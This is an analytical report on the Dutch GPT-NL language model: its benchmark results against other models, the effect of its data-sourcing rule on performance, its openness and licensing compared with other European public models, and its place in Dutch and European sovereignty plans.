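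In June 2026 Edwin Rijgersberg, the NFI's former project leader, who has since founded an AI company, compared TNO's published scores for GPT-NL with those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral Small 3.2. The project itself had used the first two as reference points. According to Open Future, the comparison covered acceptability, reading comprehension, knowledge and summarisation in Dutch, and at least two of the three models beat GPT-NL on each. None of the three had a particular focus on Dutch. The comparison left out both GPT-NL's best result, sentiment, and its worst, common sense.

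GPT-3.5 was among the models that scored above the GPT-NL base model on summarisation, so the published score does not support even a claim that GPT-NL matches it. Lensink's claim could still be true if she meant the original GPT-3 or a later, tuned version of GPT-NL, but beating GPT-3, a model from 2020, would be a modest achievement in 2026. GPT-NL also summarises better than OLMo 2, according to the March slides.

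Keller added Apertus-8B to the comparison. It is the smaller version of a public Swiss model whose developers used the open web but removed material from websites that had opted out. Apertus-8B beat GPT-NL on all four tasks with less than a third of the parameters. On Dutch knowledge it scored 41 (roughly 56% of questions right), about the same as GPT-3.5, while GPT-NL scored 2 (roughly 26%).

### Do the excuses hold?

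De Oliveira Filho and colleagues partly blame the answer format. The knowledge test requires the letter of the right option, which base models often get wrong even when they could complete a sentence with the correct fact. The objection has some merit, but Apertus-8B, also a base model, took the same test. They give the same explanation for the acceptability test, but by their own description the answers there were "correct" or "incorrect", and GPT-NL handled one-word labels well in the sentiment test.

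A separate check during training scored the Dutch common-sense test by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the complete answers, instead of using answer letters. GPT-NL still scored near chance. That is strangely low for a model that got about 80% right on an English test of everyday physical reasoning, so the machine-translated Dutch questions or the set-up may be faulty. Bad translations would also hurt rival models, though, so they can't easily explain GPT-NL's low ranking. Brinkkemper says the team corrects for benchmarks that are poorly suited to Dutch.

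Unfinished tuning is a weaker explanation for the poor knowledge score. Rijgersberg notes that tuning usually improves benchmark scores a little, but seldom dramatically. NARRATE, a European research project, tested other models on Dutch and Belgian knowledge and found that instruction tuning made almost no difference to their scores and that the pre-training text mattered most. Tuning could help more with summarising and simplifying, where a model has to learn what users want.

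Lensink offered a different defence at a hackathon in April, where she argued for a "good enough" European model, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). That is a reasonable standard for rewriting letters, for which the knowledge score should not matter much. But GPT-NL also trails on reading comprehension, summarisation and long documents, which a customer doing this work should care about. In late November 2026, TNO's project page had no newer scores and no reply to Rijgersberg or Keller.

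### Did the sourcing rule cause the weak scores?

Keller concludes that GPT-NL's developers held the model back by turning down most of the text that the law allowed them to use. He bases this on a comparison with Apertus, whose developers did not do this, but acknowledges that the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

A plausible explanation for the low knowledge scores is that the training data had almost no Dutch text from ordinary websites or Wikipedia, and so contained few plain explanations of the facts that knowledge tests cover. Rijgersberg points out that Dutch made up only around 10% of the distinct text in the training data. Upsampling raised its share to almost a quarter of what the model processed, but repeating documents such as council reports adds no new facts about geography or chemistry. The English results also fit this explanation. GPT-NL had more than three times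 as much English text as Dutch, but most of it came from old books and newspapers, and the model still scored only 10 on knowledge in English.

The comparison with Apertus doesn't show how much of its lead is due to the rule and how much to the amount of training. Apertus-8B is smaller than GPT-NL, but its makers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula as above, that took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as for GPT-NL. Some of its lead may come from this extra computation, although GPT-NL's team could not have used that much computation well without more text to train on.

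Training on web text does not guarantee good Dutch either. NARRATE found that several Mistral models scored close to random on Dutch and Belgian knowledge, although Mistral has no sourcing rule like GPT-NL's. The team also failed to reproduce OLMo 2's results, so its tuning or testing may have problems unrelated to the data. The sourcing rule probably explains much of GPT-NL's results, especially on knowledge, but its exact effect is still unknown.

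The team could test the rule's effect directly by training two models with one billion parameters each, one on GPT-NL's text and the other on web text collected under the mining exception. Both would use the same settings and 100 billion tokens. The team's code already includes a configuration for a model of this size, and training both would take less than half a percent of the computation used for GPT-NL. Models this small do poorly on knowledge tests whatever text they are trained on, but comparing the two could show how much the rule reduces performance in predicting ordinary Dutch and in simpler tasks.

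## How open and how sovereign is GPT-NL beside other European public models?

TNO announced GPT-NL in 2023 as the Netherlands' "own open AI-language model". TNO now calls it "a sovereign language model for the Netherlands" on its project page. "Sovereign" fits better than "open", because anyone can inspect most of the text GPT-NL was trained on, but only organisations with a licence can obtain the model.

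### Which parts are open?

TNO promises on the project page to publish the source code as open source and to share detailed information about the dataset. In April 2026 IO+ reported that the team had put its data pipelines on GitHub. TNO has also published the technical documentation. The public corpus makes up about 95% of the distinct training text by token count, but only about 60% of the Dutch text. For the licensed remainder, mostly newspapers, TNO promises metadata describing the collections, without the articles. Another team could repeat most of this work, but it could not recreate GPT-NL exactly without the newspapers or run it without a licence for the weights.

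Developers who call their models open usually do the opposite: they release the weights and keep the training data to themselves. Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues (2026), in *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid*, a TNO report for the Interior Ministry, distinguish five grades of openness:

- **Closed source:** users can reach the model only through its maker's online service, as with GPT-5.
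- **Open code:** the training code is public and the weights are available under conditions, but some of the data is secret. The example is Microsoft's Phi-4.
- **Open weights:** anyone can download the weights, but not the data or the training code, as with Llama 4 and Mistral 7B.
- **Open research:** weights and code are public, but some of the data is not, as with DeepSeek R1.
- **Fully open source:** everything is public, including all the training data, as with OLMo and Apertus.

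GPT-NL best fits "open code", the second-lowest grade on the scale. Van der Weide and colleagues don't grade it themselves, but elsewhere they treat it as European and "not open".

GPT-NL does worse under the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. A model must have public weights to reach even the lowest of the framework's three classes, and published code and data count only after that. GPT-NL would therefore fall outside the framework altogether, although its makers disclose far more about their data than Mistral does. This ranking suits someone who wants to run or adapt a model, but a rightholder who wants to know whether a developer used her work would learn more from GPT-NL's public corpus than from Mistral's weights.

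### Why do the partners control the weights?

TNO says on the project page that a controlled licence lets it know who uses the model and tell those users about changes, for instance after a supplier withdraws its data. It also cites security and regulatory compliance. The licence has a financial purpose too, because the partners have to recover their running costs and have promised data owners a share of the licence revenue.

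Van der Weide and colleagues explain that GPT-NL is not open source because its business model compensates data owners, so the full training data cannot be freely available. That explains why the newspaper archives are private but not why the weights are restricted, since publishers can allow training on their articles and also let the developer release the resulting model, as publishers in Norway have done. The weights are restricted because GPT-NL's customers pay for them, and free downloads would leave little revenue to share with data owners.

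The argument about withdrawn data is stronger. With a list of users, TNO can ask every customer to replace an old version, and the contract can oblige them to. Nobody can do this for a model that strangers have downloaded and copied. Being able to replace old versions mainly benefits the suppliers, who gave their text on the understanding that they could withdraw it.

According to van der Weide and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and its new product liability directive largely exempt free, open-source models, but not models that companies or institutions charge for. Because GPT-NL is not free, its partners will probably have more legal obligations than the makers of a free model. This may be an advantage for a ministry, since it has a supplier to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

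Keeping control of GPT-NL means that outsiders can't test it. Independent researchers can download Apertus and run any Dutch benchmark on it, but for GPT-NL they have only the scores that TNO chose to publish. Customers also depend on a single supplier for their licence and updates. Van der Weide and colleagues count protection from price rises and from the sudden end of a service among the main benefits of open models. A Dutch public body is a less worrying supplier than a foreign company, but it can still run out of money.

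They also warn of "open-washing", in which developers call a model open while withholding what matters, and advise the government to fix its definitions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires that people be able to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. GPT-NL does not meet that standard, and it is not the "open language model" announced in 2023 as most developers would understand the phrase.

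### How do other public models compare?

Apertus, the Swiss model whose smaller version beat GPT-NL on four Dutch tasks, is among the most open European projects. Its makers have published the weights, code and training data under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

OpenEuroLLM, an alliance of European universities, research centres and companies, uses the same licence for its first official model. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the release includes intermediate versions, training logs and code. WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026) reported on 4 December that the data from the last training phase was still to come. Prelude is a base model, and a version that follows instructions is due within weeks.

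Portugal built Amália by adapting an existing model. The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* describes how more than 60 researchers and students further trained EuroLLM-9B, an earlier European model, on European Portuguese, which large commercial models tend to mix with Brazilian Portuguese. They also extended it to handle images and longer texts. The planned uses include a citizen services assistant, a museum guide and decision support for the navy.

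Germany's Soofi S is more ambiguously open. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, call it open source, but during the beta phase users must accept conditions before downloading the base model. The model card for a later preview version says it is "not an open release" and is only for selected partners. Soofi promises a final version under a permissive licence without such access restrictions. For now, the German team also controls who gets its newest weights, but it describes this as temporary, whereas GPT-NL's licence is permanent policy.

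| Model and size in parameters | Public funding | Training text | Release terms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL, 26 billion | Dutch economics ministry, €13.5 million | Out of copyright, openly licensed, from public bodies or under contract | Weights under a controlled, paid licence | Test version February 2026 |
| Apertus, 8 and 70 billion | Swiss public institutions | Open web, minus sites that opted out | Fully open, Apache 2.0 | September 2025 |
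| Amália, built on a 9-billion model | Portugal's recovery plan, €5.5 million at first | EuroLLM's data plus European Portuguese | Weights, data and code under an open licence | Test version September 2025, since released |
| Prelude, 9 billion | Part-funded by the EU | Web and other collections in 35 languages | Fully open, Apache 2.0; some data to follow | December 2026 |
| Soofi S, 30 billion | German economics ministry | Text and code, mainly German and English | Gated beta; permissive licence promised | Announced June 2026 |
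| National Library of Norway's models | Norwegian government | Includes press text under a national agreement | Adapted Apache 2.0 with limits on use | Agreement December 2025, licence June 2026 |

The table gives funding amounts only for GPT-NL and Amália, and even these are hard to compare because Amália builds on pre-training that others had already paid for.

GPT-NL's developers had less computing power than most of these teams, but the difference in training text is much larger. Prelude was trained on about 10 trillion tokens and Soofi S on 27 trillion, against less than 2 trillion for GPT-NL, many of them repeats. By the formula used earlier, training Prelude took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly twice as many as GPT-NL. Soofi S took about as many as Prelude despite its larger training text, because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion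 parameters on each token. A somewhat larger Dutch budget could cover twice the computation, but GPT-NL's developers could not obtain five or fourteen times the text under their sourcing rule.

### Norway's deal with the press

Norway is the most useful comparison, because its government also obtained newspaper text by agreement. In December 2025 it made a deal, through the National Library of Norway, with Kopinor, a collective copyright licensing organisation acting for the country's media businesses' association. The deal covers training, maintenance and public release of Norwegian language models. Its rolling one-year cut-off lets each new model use more recent newspapers than the last.

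The agreement also set the terms on which the library must release the models. Anyone, including companies, may use them, but not to deliberately recreate training material. Users also may not use the models to run a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers in the training data, unless the copyright holders separately agree. Because of these limits, the library does not call the licence open source.

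Publishers in Norway and the Netherlands feared that a model would reproduce their articles or take their readers. The Norwegian licence forbids those uses and allows all others. GPT-NL's partners decide who gets the model, charge for it and give half the licence revenue to data owners. Dutch publishers therefore earn money if GPT-NL sells, but it has no customers yet, and the need to charge for it keeps the model closed. The Norwegian arrangement shows that a developer can train a model on current newspapers with permission and still let the public download it.

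### What is sovereign about GPT-NL, and what is not?

Van der Weide and colleagues assess how European a model is by its ownership, its data and hosting, and the languages and values it was trained on. GPT-NL does well on all three, but Apertus fails a strict test of origin because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area.

Ownership is GPT-NL's clearest advantage over Mistral, the French company that makes Europe's best-known models. GPT-NL belongs to public organisations that are not for sale, while foreign investors could buy or steer Mistral. Van der Weide and colleagues note that 30% of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) moved away between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States.

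Customers choose where the model runs. An organisation that installs GPT-NL on its own servers can keep its documents there, and the model works without a connection to TNO. But a model of this size needs servers with specialised chips, and officials at the ministry's workshops said that not every public body has the equipment or the staff. Those that don't would need the planned hosted version, and its sovereignty would depend on the host. Mistral's models, for example, are also available through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Van der Weide and colleagues classify even Amazon's "European Sovereign Cloud" as non-European, and name STACKIT in Germany and Previder in the Netherlands as European alternatives.

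The choice of host also affects which law applies. European law does little to distinguish GPT-NL, since the AI Act covers every provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it comes from. But a European provider that uses a European host can avoid conflicting foreign law, above all the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad.

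Much of the technology behind GPT-NL is foreign. The partners trained it on Nvidia chips, followed Meta's published Llama 3 design and share their work through American websites. The design and the websites are minor dependencies, because nobody can take back a published design and the team can move its files. The chips are a bigger problem, because customers need chips to run GPT-NL and a successor would need many more, although nobody can easily withdraw those already in Snellius.

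Germany also relies on Nvidia chips. On 19 October 2026 its government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more of them to the country, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros. The researchers quoted in Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, considered the deal sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications of AI.

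### The loss of Claude Fable 5

In mid-June 2026 a US authority blocked companies outside the United States overnight from using Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model from the American company Anthropic. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) quotes Jörg Bienert, whose association coordinates the Soofi project, as calling this a risk that European companies, authorities and operators of critical infrastructure "have to take seriously". Bienert has his own model to promote, but the risk he describes is no longer hypothetical.

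Its effect on Dutch policy is harder to isolate. The parliamentary motion urging the government to become a GPT-NL customer dates from about the same time, 17 June, but its stated reasons concern government purchasing. Van der Weide and colleagues refer in August to "recent geopolitical developments" in general. Dutch politicians were already worried about dependence on American suppliers, including for DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to government services.

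The block is a good argument for keeping a model's weights on one's own machines, where no foreign authority can switch them off. It is a weaker argument for building a model from scratch, because a downloaded copy of Llama, Mistral or Apertus would also have kept working. GPT-NL could not have replaced Fable for programming or difficult analysis, but it might have kept a service for summarising documents or rewriting letters running.

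### Build a model or adapt one?

In TNO's progress report, Lokke Moerel, GPT-NL's legal adviser, argues that Europe has no bargaining power if it only regulates. She proposes that Europe invest in its own infrastructure and services that meet its laws and public values, and make sure that no single supplier within global networks can bring it to a halt. She wants Europe to be strong enough to cooperate without being vulnerable, not to isolate itself.

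Moerel also sees an economic benefit, because some of the money that now goes to foreign cloud and AI companies could pay Dutch and European ones to develop technology. She hopes a sovereign cloud will soon offer GPT-NL as an online service. She accepts this will cost money, and would rather see a few uses scaled up properly than ten separate ones at once. She says other EU countries are asking how the Dutch persuaded the publishers and what say the publishers have in the project.

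Moerel's argument about bargaining power is persuasive, but a threat to leave a supplier works only if the alternative is good enough to switch to. Critics of building from scratch can accept her whole argument and still prefer to create that alternative by adapting an open model.

The case for adapting an existing model begins with how well such models already handle Dutch. *Dutch Needs Its Own AI Models* (Van der Meulen, 2026) reports that Lensink herself and Tanguy Coenen of the Flemish research institute imec recently showed that most large models understand and write Dutch quite well. Van der Meulen, a linguist, still wants Dutch models because he thinks existing ones struggle with Dutch and Flemish culture and reflect an English-speaking view of the world, which matters most on subjects such as politics and gender. If he is right, existing models lack Dutch content, which developers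 can add without starting from scratch. GPT-NL's near-chance score on Dutch knowledge suggests that training from scratch has not supplied that content.

Suitable models are available. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes a model nearly as large as GPT-NL that covers all 24 official EU languages, including Dutch. Prelude's training data also includes Dutch, and a government can continue training from its published intermediate versions. Small teams can do this too. HostYourAI, a company in Groningen, trains open models further on Dutch data for its assistant Loes.ai. Sanders (2026) reports in *Kort* that, by the company's count, Loes.ai has more than 12,000 active users a day, about half of them in the Netherlands. Loes.ai is a consumer chat service, so its user count is little evidence of how well it would suit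 official work, but GPT-NL has not yet reached the public.

The best reply is that an adapted model inherits whatever its base model learned, including from data of uncertain provenance. Prelude's training data includes large collections of filtered web pages, a kind of source that GPT-NL's team avoided because it was unclear whether their owners had opted out. A Dutch version of Prelude would probably write better than GPT-NL for less money, but its developers could not tell a publisher that they had used only text they were sure they could use. Many organisations may have little reason to pay for that assurance if they don't need it, but those that do need it have few alternatives to GPT-NL, none of which was also trained on Dutch newspapers under contract.

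Anyone who wants to adapt a foreign model to Dutch can use GPT-NL's public corpus, so part of the Dutch investment would be useful even if few organisations license the model.

### GPT-NL in Dutch and European plans

The national digitalisation strategy gives priority to open-source or European applications. Officials at the Interior Ministry's workshops in March 2026 summarised this as "open or European, unless", with organisations expected to explain any other choice. GPT-NL would qualify as European, but so would Mistral, and Llama could qualify as open, so the rule does not guarantee that organisations will choose GPT-NL. Van der Weide and colleagues write that, as far as anyone knows, the government mostly uses American models in practice. Workshop participants found that closed commercial models did better on many measures.

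TNO leads GPT-NL and also advises the ministry on how to choose between models. It has built a trial tool for this purpose, which ranks 19 models according to the user's priorities. It also recommends a public ranking based on civil servants' experience with open and European models. That ranking would be a fairer test of GPT-NL than TNO's own judgement that GPT-NL sometimes scores better on sovereignty than technically more open models.

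Civil servants already have a sovereign chat tool called Vlam, short for "safe local AI models" in Dutch. The government's IT provider, SSC-ICT, developed it with the intelligence service AIVD. Monterie (2026), in *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren*, reports that SSC-ICT supplies Vlam to several ministries, including Finance and Health, and expected a broad rollout in the second half of 2026. In a survey of 285 users, 82% used it at least weekly and 77% noticed time savings. Monterie describes the underlying models only in general terms, as auditable and under Dutch control.

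Vlam is mainly used for editing, translating, brainstorming and summarising, which overlap with GPT-NL's core tasks. Since Vlam is a platform and GPT-NL a model, SSC-ICT could in principle offer GPT-NL through it, and this might be the quickest way to reach thousands of civil servants. But Vlam also shows that the government can keep its data and models under Dutch control without waiting for GPT-NL. However, users are not allowed to put confidential or privacy-sensitive information into Vlam, and GPT-NL's partners are aiming at work that involves such information.

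GPT-NL's links with Europe are still loose. Lensink's plan for a "GPT-EU" has no announced partners or budget. SURF provides a more concrete connection, because it is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM. The Taalunie, the Dutch-Flemish body for language policy, set up a working group on AI for Dutch in January 2026. Its May action plan proposes a centre of expertise and data infrastructure shared by the Netherlands and Flanders, so that separate projects can build on each other. Van der Meulen, a former Taalunie adviser, notes that this is still only a plan and will need substantial funding.
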